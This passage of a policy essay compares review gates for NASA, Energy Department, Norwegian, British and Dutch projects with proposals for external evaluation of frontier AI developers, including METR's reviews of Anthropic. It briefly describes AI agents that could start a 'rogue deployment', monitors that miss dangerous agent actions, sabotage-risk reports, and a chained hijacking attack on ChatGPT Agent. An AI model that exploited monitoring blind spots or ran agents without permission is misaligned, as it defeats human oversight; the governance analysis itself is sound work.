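A nuclear facility also needs a safety analysis that gets more detailed at each stage. Operators cannot start work until the department has approved the final version and checked that they are ready. The official who releases the money therefore depends on evidence about safety as well as delivery. The British workbooks mostly leave safety to other processes. This is the most useful feature of the American scheme for people who worry about what an AI model could do once it works.

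### Norway's two external reviews

Norway has fewer gates, but politicians make the decision at each one. Since 2000 the government has required an outside review before parliament votes money for a large project, and in 2005 it added a review at an earlier stage. Both now apply to projects expected to cost more than 1 billion kroner, with a lower threshold for computer systems. Private consultants carry out the reviews under framework contracts with the Ministry of Finance, which selects the firms by competition. This makes it harder for a ministry that wants a new railway to choose a sympathetic reviewer.

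The earlier review, known as QA1, happens once an agency has compared several ways of meeting a need, such as a bridge, a tunnel and a better ferry. The comparison must include carrying on as before. The consultants check the agency's work and do their own economic analysis, and the cabinet then decides which option, if any, should go on to detailed planning.

QA2 comes when that planning is complete. The consultants make their own estimate of the cost, as a range of probabilities, and recommend a budget. Parliament then votes on the project and sets a cost frame, which is the most the project may cost without another vote. The frame is usually close to the figure that the consultants think the project has an 85 per cent chance of staying under. The agency gets a smaller budget, which it has roughly an even chance of meeting, and must ask its ministry for any money between that budget and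 the frame.

Consultants who review public projects in Norway also have no power to stop them. In 2012, consultants judged a planned ship tunnel through the Stad peninsula to be poor value, but governments kept planning it for more than a decade. The cabinet had the finding and chose to proceed, as elected politicians are entitled to do, so the review did not fail in the usual sense.

### The cost records

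Norway's published results are good. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, who follow the scheme for the government, reported in 2013 that about 80 per cent of the first 40 projects to finish had stayed within their cost frames. Together, the 40 projects cost less than parliament had allowed.

But a frame with an 85 per cent chance of success should hold for about 34 projects out of 40, and it held for 32, or 80 per cent. The result mainly suggests that the consultants' estimates were honest, which is valuable to a parliament choosing between projects, but it doesn't show that anyone built a road more cheaply.

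NASA's record is worse, though a few projects account for much of the cost overruns and delays. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has kept NASA's management of major projects on its list of high-risk activities for more than three decades. GAO's *NASA* (2026) covers 18 projects that had passed decision C. Measured against their baselines, their combined overruns were nearly $4.7 billion and their combined delays were 14 years. In the latest year, though, only three reported cost overruns and two reported delays, which totalled two months.

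The Orion crew capsule accounted for almost three-quarters of the accumulated overrun, and all the other projects together accounted for roughly $1.2 billion. Overruns were also concentrated in a few projects in the past. According to GAO's *NASA* (2025), most major projects that had completed development since 2009 avoided significant overruns, but three of the 53 it analysed accounted for almost half the total.

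GAO also finds that NASA still has trouble controlling the cost of its most expensive and highest-priority projects. This is probably because they are the hardest to build and also the hardest to refuse. An official who stopped Orion at a Key Decision Point would also be stopping the country's return to the Moon. That difficulty in refusing gives reason to doubt that a gate would hold back an AI company's flagship model.

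The Energy Department has an even worse record. Congress's auditors put its contract management on their high-risk list in 1990. In August 2023 they reported that the biggest projects under construction at its nuclear weapons agency were together more than $2 billion over budget and almost ten years late. One of them, the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee, was approved in 2018 with a $6.5 billion budget and a 2025 completion date. The department has since raised the cost to more than $10 billion and moved completion into the 2030s.

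The department can stop a project when it wants to. In 2007 it began building a plant in South Carolina to turn plutonium from weapons into reactor fuel, at an expected cost of $4.8 billion. By 2018 it expected the total to be about $17 billion, and it cancelled the plant partway through construction, eleven years after the gate at which it could have refused the project at little cost.

### What the cost records cannot show

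The difference between the Norwegian and American results may come from the projects rather than the gates. Most of the Norwegian projects were roads, railways, buildings and military equipment. Engineers have a lot of experience building roads, but nobody had built Orion before. If Norway had applied its review system to the American projects, its figures might look much worse.

The greater difficulty is that nobody knows what would have happened without the reviews. Without Key Decision Points, Orion might have cost the same or twice as much. To find out, a researcher would need similar projects that had no such reviews, and governments seldom leave large projects unreviewed for the sake of research.

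The overrun figures also depend on the gate, because overruns are measured from that point. Cost increases between the first public announcement and decision C, or before QA2, don't count. A reviewer who persuades an agency to raise its estimate from $2 billion to $3 billion will make a later overrun disappear without saving any money. That may still be good work, since the people approving the project will know its real cost, but the statistics can't distinguish it from better management. The statistics also omit projects that never went ahead, because those have no final cost, so they would miss the benefit of stopping bad projects early even if that was a gate's most valuable work.

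Norway is probably the best place to run a test, because its scheme applies only above a cost threshold. Researchers could compare projects just above the threshold with similar ones just below it, though they would need to check that agencies were not lowering their estimates to avoid review. Even a clear result would be about cost. Most people who want outside review of AI training care more about whether a gate would stop something dangerous, and the record of these schemes offers little evidence on that.

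### What a government could withhold from an AI developer

All these gates work because a project has to return for permission or money to continue. A NASA project can't enter its next phase without permission, so an official can stop it by doing nothing. But an AI company that has raised its own money can start its next training run when its managers choose, so anyone outside the company who wants to stop the run has to act, usually quickly.

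Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that governments use access to advanced chips, rather than money, as leverage over AI companies. Companies would first notify the government of very large training runs. Later they would submit a safety case before each run, and eventually they might need regulators' approval to begin, as rocket launches do. A company that refused to comply would lose the right to accumulate the chips needed for such a run. Regulators might also decide whether it could release the finished model. This would recreate NASA's arrangement, in which work cannot proceed without explicit approval. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would be much weaker if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing.

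If reviewers don't report to someone who can stop the programme, the developer also sets the timetable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra before its public release. SecureBio had agreed to five business days and got four, although the evaluators' own voluntary standard says that at least 20 are often necessary. The review had to fit in before the release, which a real gate would have delayed until the review was finished.

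### Where an evaluator can take a finding

Suppose an evaluator working inside an AI company finds that the software that monitors its internal AI agents misses a third of their most dangerous actions. The company plans to start a larger training run in two weeks. Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements for what might happen next.

Without a formal procedure, the evaluator reports a problem to the company and hopes the company will fix it. This sometimes works well. When METR's assessor at Anthropic found a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored, the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report on that assessment describes no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix a problem the assessor found. In the invented case, the evaluator could do little if the team responsible said it would look at the problem after the run.

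The company could instead require the evaluator to report to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This sends the finding to someone outside the team whose work is in question and makes one person accountable for the response. It is cheap and easy to set up, but that employee may lack the authority to delay an expensive run or may have reasons to downplay the problem.

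A third arrangement lets the evaluator take a finding to the board of directors or another oversight body, which may be able to overrule management, if the company's response is inadequate. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone must first define when a finding is serious enough to escalate, but they leave that question open. An evaluator who has left the site may also not learn until the next visit that the company did nothing.

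Under the last arrangement, particularly serious findings go to a government body in a report with few redactions. The company and the evaluator could agree in advance which body would receive it and what would justify sending it, such as a likely breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The government may have powers to investigate and compel a remedy. But this could lead companies that currently admit evaluators voluntarily to stop doing so.

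Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting findings in successive steps, first to a senior employee and then to the board. They would add government as assessments mature, but accept that this may be difficult while assessments are voluntary. This is a sensible way to start, but for now findings reach only people who work for the company or direct it. The companies least willing to act on a finding are also the least likely to agree to share it outside the company.

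### The two company oversight bodies

Charnock and colleagues give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples of bodies that might receive a finding. The two bodies have quite different powers.

The OpenAI committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that let the committee require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee also oversees model development, but the terms specifically mention halting releases, and it is less clear that the committee could halt a training run or make staff stop using a model internally.

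Anthropic's Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect up to a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. If they learned that management had ignored a serious finding, they could question the directors and eventually replace some of them. Anthropic's published account of the Trust describes no direct power to halt a run or a release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

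In the invented case, the committee might be able to demand better monitoring before the run began. The trustees would have to persuade the directors to demand it, and would have only two weeks to replace the board if the directors refused. Neither body can act until someone tells it about the problem, so the reporting route matters as much as the body's powers.

### What laws and agreements require

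European law comes closest to giving the findings to someone who can stop a release. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless, for instance, they have searched properly for evaluators and found none. They report the results to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but it is a convenient way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

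Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers mostly apply once a model is on the market. A developer does not need the AI Office's permission to begin training, and it can release a model without waiting for the office to finish reviewing information about it.

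The United States has no equivalent national law. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules. NPR reports that no law yet requires third-party evaluations. Both can be true if an "evaluation" means a test of a model, because a compliance auditor might only check that a company had followed its published procedures. An annual audit may also come months after an important training run.

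New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but they will not need any official's approval to train or release a model.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 originally provided for the state's attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify developers. A certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits, and would lose it if the body withdrew the certificate. That would give a reviewer some leverage, though a company confident of winning in court might not value the protection. AB 1405 proposed a public register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but did not require developers to hire an auditor.

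In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord. NPR reports that they pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess their safety practices. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that carried on after a damning assessment would at most be breaking a promise.

The US government may already operate a less orderly gate. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of leading models on criteria it has not specified. ARI is an advocacy group that wants a federal law, and this description supports its case for one. If the description is accurate, companies face somebody who can stop them, but neither they nor their reviewers can know what evidence would satisfy that person.

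ARI's own proposal would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have started at least one very large run. Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework met federal standards. An examiner who saw an imminent danger would have to report it immediately, and senior officials could then order a halt to development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

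The time limit protects companies from an official who acts on a whim, but it leaves the burden on the government, which would have three days to turn a technical finding into a legal case. Elsewhere in its proposal, ARI shifts part of that burden to developers, who would have to state in advance the conditions under which they would stop. If anyone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until the dispute was resolved. This second rule is closer to what NASA does, and might matter more in practice than the emergency power. OpenAI has made a related proposal to require safety cases before training continues.

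### Lobbying and preparing for the gate

The main objection to linking reviews with the power to stop a programme is that people will try to influence the report and will prepare for the review instead of doing the work. There is some evidence for this. Few people will lobby a reviewer whose report nobody has to act on, but if the report could lead to a programme losing its funding, everyone who depends on the programme has a reason to soften it. Owners will also have engineers spend months on slides and rehearsals when they should be looking for faults, and the programme will look better during the review than it usually does.

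For *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025), the NASA Office of Inspector General surveyed people who had served on the boards or managed the projects under review. It concluded that board members would benefit from being able to express their opinions "without undue influence" and from getting the project's data sooner. Writing about AI, Charnock and colleagues warn that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to select documents and influence how its staff behave.

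The usual safeguard against a project manager winning over the reviewers is to leave the decision to someone else. In all three public schemes the reviewers only advise, so the manager still has to convince an official or a parliament. NASA also leaves little time for persuasion, because the review board's chair must send the first summary within two days. The board can see the files 100 days early, while many are still drafts, so the project can't easily show it only polished work. Under NASA's handbook, projects are not supposed to do extra work to prepare files for this early access.

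AI developers could find it harder to rehearse for a review if evaluators worked permanently in their building and saw ordinary working days as well as the week of the review. Charnock and colleagues favour this kind of continuous assessment, and suggest unannounced checks as one option where it isn't yet possible. They concede that a surprise visit may be expensive if a company has to pause or alter a large training run to accommodate it.

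Preparation is also less of a problem when the only way to pass a test is to fix what it checks. The invented Larkfield had to run half its machine without too many faults before the main training run, and the engineers could prepare for that only by fixing the machine. But a developer that knows exactly which questions its model will face can train the model to answer them well and change nothing else. Whoever sets the conditions for a gate can address much of this objection by choosing tests like Larkfield's.

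Lobbying is harder to deal with, because if the reviewer doesn't make the decision, the pressure shifts to the person who does. That person may already be on the project's side. In 2015 NASA closed the central office that had managed its review boards and gave the job to the mission directorates. For projects below the top category, the head of a directorate now approves the board's members, receives its findings and decides whether the directorate's own project continues. NASA's Office of Inspector General calls this a potential conflict of interest. It examined 30 programmes and projects and found that directorates completed key steps of the process late, did not complete them or did not document them. NASA has since appointed a chief programme management officer, but the officer has a small staff and no authority over how the directorates run their reviews.

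An AI company's board is in a similar position, since its directors answer for the company's success as well as its safety. Reporting to the board is still better than reporting only to the manager of the training run, because directors are less committed to a particular date. But if a finding could make the company lose its lead over a rival, it should go to at least one recipient who would lose nothing by a delay. Norway comes nearest to this by giving a role in the review to its Ministry of Finance, which isn't responsible for building roads. The Energy Department does something similar with its separate project office. The AI equivalent would have to be a public body with the power to say no.

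Reporting to a body that can stop the programme would make some employees more guarded. An engineer who knows that her remark could halt a training run and cost her colleagues their bonuses has more reason to stay silent than one whose remark goes to a sympathetic owner. New Zealand's escalation rule partly addresses this by requiring that the warning be passed on, but not the report. An AI regulator could similarly start with the rating and the reasons for it, and ask for the underlying evidence only if the company disputed them.

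## The case for publishing the findings

A board or regulator can receive a bad review and do nothing, and people outside may never learn that it could have acted. Supporters of publication argue that anyone who pays for a programme, or would suffer if it went wrong, has a right to see the findings, even if the officials in charge already have them. For a publicly funded railway, that includes taxpayers. Few people outside an AI company pay for its training runs, but a model that helped someone attack a hospital's network would harm patients who never agreed to the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the people most affected by advanced AI systems have little ability to scrutinise or contest what developers do.

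Supporters also expect publication to put pressure on owners. An owner can easily ignore private advice, but once the advice is public, politicians, journalists and customers can repeatedly ask what has changed. People may have a right to a finding even if publishing it changes nothing. But the claim about pressure is a prediction about how owners behave, and there is some evidence on it from governments that already publish reviews.

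### Britain's annual list of ratings

Since 2013 the British government has published the delivery ratings of its major projects about once a year. Departments release the reviewers' colour rating for each project, along with its dates, budget, expected whole-life cost and a short commentary. They write the commentary themselves and do not release the review, so readers get the department's explanation of the rating but not the reviewers' reasons for it.

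Departments can withhold anything that is exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, for instance because publishing it would endanger national security or weaken the government's position in a commercial negotiation. In March 2025 the list covered 213 projects with a combined whole-life cost of £996 billion. The table compares the ratings in the first list with those from about a decade later, after the government had dropped the intermediate colours.

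| Rating | September 2012 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 32 | 23 |
| Amber/Green | 49 | no longer used |
| Amber | 58 | 185 |
| Amber/Red | 23 | no longer used |
| Red | 8 | 28 |
| Withheld | 21 | 8 |
| Total | 191 | 244 |

Of the 236 projects with a published rating in 2023, 78 per cent were Amber. An Amber project may have one awkward contract or may have only just avoided a Red, and a taxpayer can't tell which without reading the review.

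The list also comes out late. It normally gives projects' ratings as of 31 March and appears in the summer, but the government did not publish the ratings for March 2024 until January 2025. The first list, in May 2013, gave Universal Credit the Amber/Red rating it had held the previous September. By May, the head of the authority that carried out the reviews had spent about three months leading an emergency redesign of the programme.

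A large government AI machine could appear on the list, which has included a supercomputer for the Met Office, the national weather service. The delay in publication would matter more for AI because a training run could finish before the public saw the programme's rating. If the invented Larkfield programme had started its 77-day training run on 1 April, the run would have finished in mid-June, and the public would have learned in July that the programme was rated Amber before the run began.

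### The Dutch council on government computing

The Netherlands publishes much more about fewer projects. A parliamentary inquiry into failed government computer projects reported in 2014, and in 2015 the government set up a bureau to review the riskiest projects. An independent advisory council, the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, took over the work in 2021. Ministries notify it of projects that will spend at least €5 million on computing, and it chooses which to examine.

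The council sends its advice to the responsible minister, who must forward all of it to parliament with a response, normally within about four weeks. The advice consists of a written argument and recommendations, with no overall colour rating. Members of parliament can therefore see why the reviewers are worried and what the minister plans to do, often while the project can still change course. A British MP who reads the annual list doesn't see the reviewers' reasons and has little chance of getting them while changes are still possible.

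The council mostly judges whether a project is feasible and well managed, so, like a Gateway review, it can overlook the danger a project would pose if it succeeded. Its way of publishing findings is still a better model for AI than the British list, because a four-week delay leaves time to act on the findings during a training programme that lasts several months.

### Publishing the verdict or the evidence

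People who want published reviews of AI developers disagree about how much the reviews should contain. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. They argue that openness alone can't create well-founded trust, because many details of a developer's safeguards are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. Investors rely on financial auditors for a similar reason.

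The public version would still state what the auditors examined, how confident they were in their conclusions, and what they recommended. Each finding would list the conditions under which it held and would lapse if those conditions changed. For example, a finding that a company monitored its AI agents well might lapse when the company replaced the monitor. A British rating, by contrast, stays on the public list until the next edition, even if the project has collapsed.

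*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, discusses a narrower kind of review, which checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. It suggests "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" approaches to each design question, including what to disclose, and lists damage to the company's reputation among the drawbacks of review. Outsiders would learn from a published finding of compliance that the company had kept its promises, but they would still need to judge whether those promises were strict enough.

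The quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend would include the supporting evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company would then report publicly which recommendations it would adopt and how, and publish regular updates on its progress. This public response would probably put the most pressure on the company, because outsiders could check whether it had kept specific promises.

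Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She argues that auditors can't yet verify much, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She concludes that outside investigators should work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

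She expects publication to bring three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they seldom share in private because of legal and commercial obstacles. Scientists with no stake in a company's success could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which they can't do if an evaluator releases only a verdict.

Cotra disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly about whether the field has experts whose judgement a layperson can safely rely on. Accountants have had a long time to agree on what a sound set of accounts looks like. If AI evaluators haven't reached that point, publishing a verdict without evidence means asking readers for trust that evaluators haven't yet earned. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, so she treats publishing the evidence as an aim rather than a rule.

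What evaluators may publish depends on their contracts with the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic was developing in October 2026. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, but it can require some redactions from those in the upper two.

### Four developers in one report

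METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the closest thing the AI industry has had to a review of several programmes at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

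METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

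No outsider could have reached this conclusion by testing released products, because it depends on unreleased models and on how companies monitor them. The report therefore serves the public's right to know quite well, but it puts much less pressure on any particular company, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies and let them anonymise non-public information. A customer who read it would learn that the industry had a problem but not whose monitoring most needed fixing, whereas the British list at least names the project.

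METR disclosed other compromises. Before approving its non-public information for release, any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It said that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced these decisions, though a cautious investigator might have made the same ones anyway.

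### What METR added to Anthropic's own report

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are its own assessments of the dangers of its models and the adequacy of its safeguards. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, partly concerned AI that speeds up AI research, for which Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic would reach the threshold when its AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened within its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold.

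METR read a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and a lot of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Readers of the public report could not have known how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI speed-up was to a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".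 METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence can be accurate and still mislead, because a factor of 1.97 is less than 2 but a reader would probably have guessed something like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's broader judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

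In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

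The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most fit the data about equally well. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was. However, the data include unreleased models that outsiders had never seen, and these made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

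METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80 per cent of the increase was due to AI itself. Readers mostly have to take its word for this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published details still help readers avoid some mistakes. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Readers can see why METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

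The findings came out sooner than in Britain, but still with delays. METR's study of acceleration appeared a week after its access to Anthropic's data ended, but the public waited almost four months for its verdict on the July models. That delay matters if each model is used to help build the next.

### Whether publication leads to correction

HS2, the British high-speed railway, shows how hard it is to tell whether a published rating led to a decision. In its July 2023 list, the government rated two sections Red: the main line from London to Birmingham, and an extension from there towards Crewe. In October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, cancelled the extension along with the rest of the northern route, but kept the main line. Both sections had the same rating, so he probably treated them differently because builders were already at work on the main line. Sunak gave rising costs as a main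 reason for the cancellation.

A Dutch case is more encouraging. In July 2017 the interior minister, Ronald Plasterk, stopped a project to modernise the population register after a critical review by the bureau that preceded the present council. The government had already spent about €100 million. Plasterk knew that parliament would see the review, so if he had continued, he would have had to defend that choice in public. He might still have stopped the project if he had received the same advice privately.

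The response was faster in the United States, where the federal government opened the IT Dashboard, a public website that rated its large computing investments, in June 2009. The next month the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended 45 projects that were late or over budget, and it later cancelled 12 of them. The government's chief information officer gave the website some of the credit. But the department also had a new technology chief with stricter rules for failing projects, and gathering the same figures for private use could have had much the same effect.

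METR's earlier work with Anthropic has the same ambiguity. METR reviewed a February 2026 report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users or developer. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version to match. In the spring, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that another February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) again expected a revision, and released both its original and updated reviews so that readers could compare them.

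METR's criticism seems to have led Anthropic to revise its text in the sabotage case. Anthropic sent the revision before METR's review became public, so publication can't have caused the change, but the prospect of publication may have. To separate the effect of that prospect from the effect of the criticism, one would need to compare a company that received equally good criticism and knew it would stay private.

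The November reports got a more public response. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. Private advice would not normally produce a public promise with a rough date, although the promise does not show whether the new steps will be effective.

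Publication also reached people who would not have seen a private report. KSL reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, so prospective investors could read METR's findings before deciding whether to buy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi urged Congress to subpoena the unredacted report. Such outside scrutiny gives people who bear some of the risk a chance to act on it, though it does not itself correct anything inside the company.

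### Ratings that drift towards the acceptable

Publication gives owners a reason to fix a problem, but also a reason to seek a milder description of it. American experience suggests that the second incentive is strong. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, assessed the risk of 95 investments on the federal IT Dashboard and compared its results with the published ratings. GAO found more risk than the published rating showed in 60 cases, the same level in 22 and less in 13.

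If the differences had been honest disagreements, they should have fallen about equally on both sides. But the agencies' own chief information officers had assigned the ratings, so each was rating work their own department was responsible for. Out-of-date information also explained some of the differences. Similarly, publishing an AI company's rating of itself may do little good unless somebody else can check it.

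British reviewers sit outside the department that owns the project, which should help prevent drift. We can't tell from the colours in the table whether drift occurred. Among projects with a published rating, the share rated Red rose from 5 per cent in 2012 to 12 per cent in 2023. If the old Amber/Reds count as Reds, the share fell from 18 per cent to 12 per cent. The projects also changed over that period, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

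Universal Credit offers firmer evidence for publishing. In the list published in 2014, the government gave the programme a category of its own, "reset", instead of rating it Red or Amber. The label had some logic, since a programme is hard to rate in the middle of a redesign. But the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending for the House of Commons, suspected an attempt to keep information secret and prevent scrutiny. The committee could object to the label because the list had been published.

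Bad findings can also go unpublished. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publishing. That is a good sign for this review, but readers who see only published reviews can't tell how many others were vetoed. Nor can they tell how many companies have left an assessment if companies can do so without disclosing it.

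A developer that sets its own safety thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy. There can be good reasons for an update, such as a clearer definition or a better way to measure progress. Outsiders can judge those reasons only if they can read the old and new versions together, along with an estimate of where the company stood under each.

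## The case for withholding findings on security grounds

A report that lets outsiders check an AI developer's claims could also help people who want to steal from the developer or attack it. To judge a training programme well, reviewers have to learn how the model works, how the developer trained it, what it can do and where its safeguards fail. Most employees know only part of this, but a good report puts it all in one document, so a thief can look for that file instead of searching the developer's whole network.

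People who take this view usually accept outside review but want to limit the details to people who can act on them and keep them secret, perhaps a board committee, a regulator and a few vetted specialists. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says outside assessments should be secure as well as rigorous.

Even when only a few people receive a report, it needs protection, because each copy creates another opportunity for theft. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents in July and August 2026, OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators on site, and the evaluators' OpenAI-issued devices never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Such precautions make sense for some of what reviewers learn, but some kinds of information in a report are more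 dangerous than others.

### What an outsider could do with the details

A model's architecture is the design of its network, including how its parts connect. Rival companies and hostile states with AI programmes are best placed to use this information. If a new design cut the computing needed to train a model by 30 per cent, a rival that copied it could train as though it had about 1.43 times as many chips (1 ÷ 0.7). Even a sentence confirming that the design works could save the rival months of failed experiments. The secret loses its value once others find the same idea or a better one, which probably takes a year or two. This happens sooner if the company releases the model's parameters, because the file reveals much of the design.

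Rivals would also like to know the company's training methods, such as how it selects data and how it scores the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Reviewers often need the same information, because they can hardly judge whether training encouraged a model to deceive people without knowing what the graders rewarded. The amount of computing used is less sensitive, since outsiders can often estimate it from purchases of chips and electricity. The layout of a data centre's power and cooling is more useful to a saboteur than to a rival, and it stays sensitive as long as the building is in use.

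Criminals and hostile states could immediately use a weakness that is published before it is repaired. If the weakness lets them copy the model's parameters, they get the finished model without paying to train it. If it is a blind spot in the software that monitors AI agents, the agents might exploit it. Agents can search the web, and developers train new models on text from the web, so a published description could reach the systems the software monitors. The danger lasts until the company has repaired the weakness and someone has checked the repair.

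Reviewers can also misjudge which weaknesses matter. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from CAISI, a US government centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, in an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. If reviewers had published the two flaws because they looked harmless, an attacker would have had most of what this attack required.

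The public needs only part of what a review finds about dangerous capabilities. The finding that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon is a warning to governments and hospitals, though an attacker could also learn from it which model to try. The test questions, the answers and the prompts that defeated the safeguards are much more dangerous. Some of them will stay dangerous for decades, because a method of making a toxin still works after a new model comes out.

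The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* urges evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the setting it represents. According to a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the paper advises evaluators to be as open as possible but to withhold weapons-related and cyber datasets and ways of getting past safeguards. Reasons for withholding material include preventing misuse and avoiding contamination, which makes a test worthless because the model has already trained on its questions. To avoid contamination, SecureBio keeps some of its test tasks from everyone, including developers. It doesn't share the solutions to its other private tasks, and it reports summary scores so that a company can't train its model to pass particular tasks.

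Customer data is the easiest kind of information to deal with. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and business plans, and a blackmailer could use these details against them for the rest of their lives. The public gains almost nothing from seeing this data, and reviewers can usually report totals instead. Anthropic keeps customer data from METR altogether. This probably limits what METR can learn about how outsiders misuse Claude, but few customers would want METR to see their data.

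### Security, trade secrets and embarrassment

Companies tend to call all withheld findings "confidential", which hides the reasons for withholding them. The reasons differ according to who would be harmed by disclosure. Withholding a detail that an attacker could use to break into a hospital's network protects people who had no part in the programme. Withholding one that a rival could use to build a cheaper model mainly protects shareholders, and withholding one that shows only that a manager ignored a warning protects the manager.

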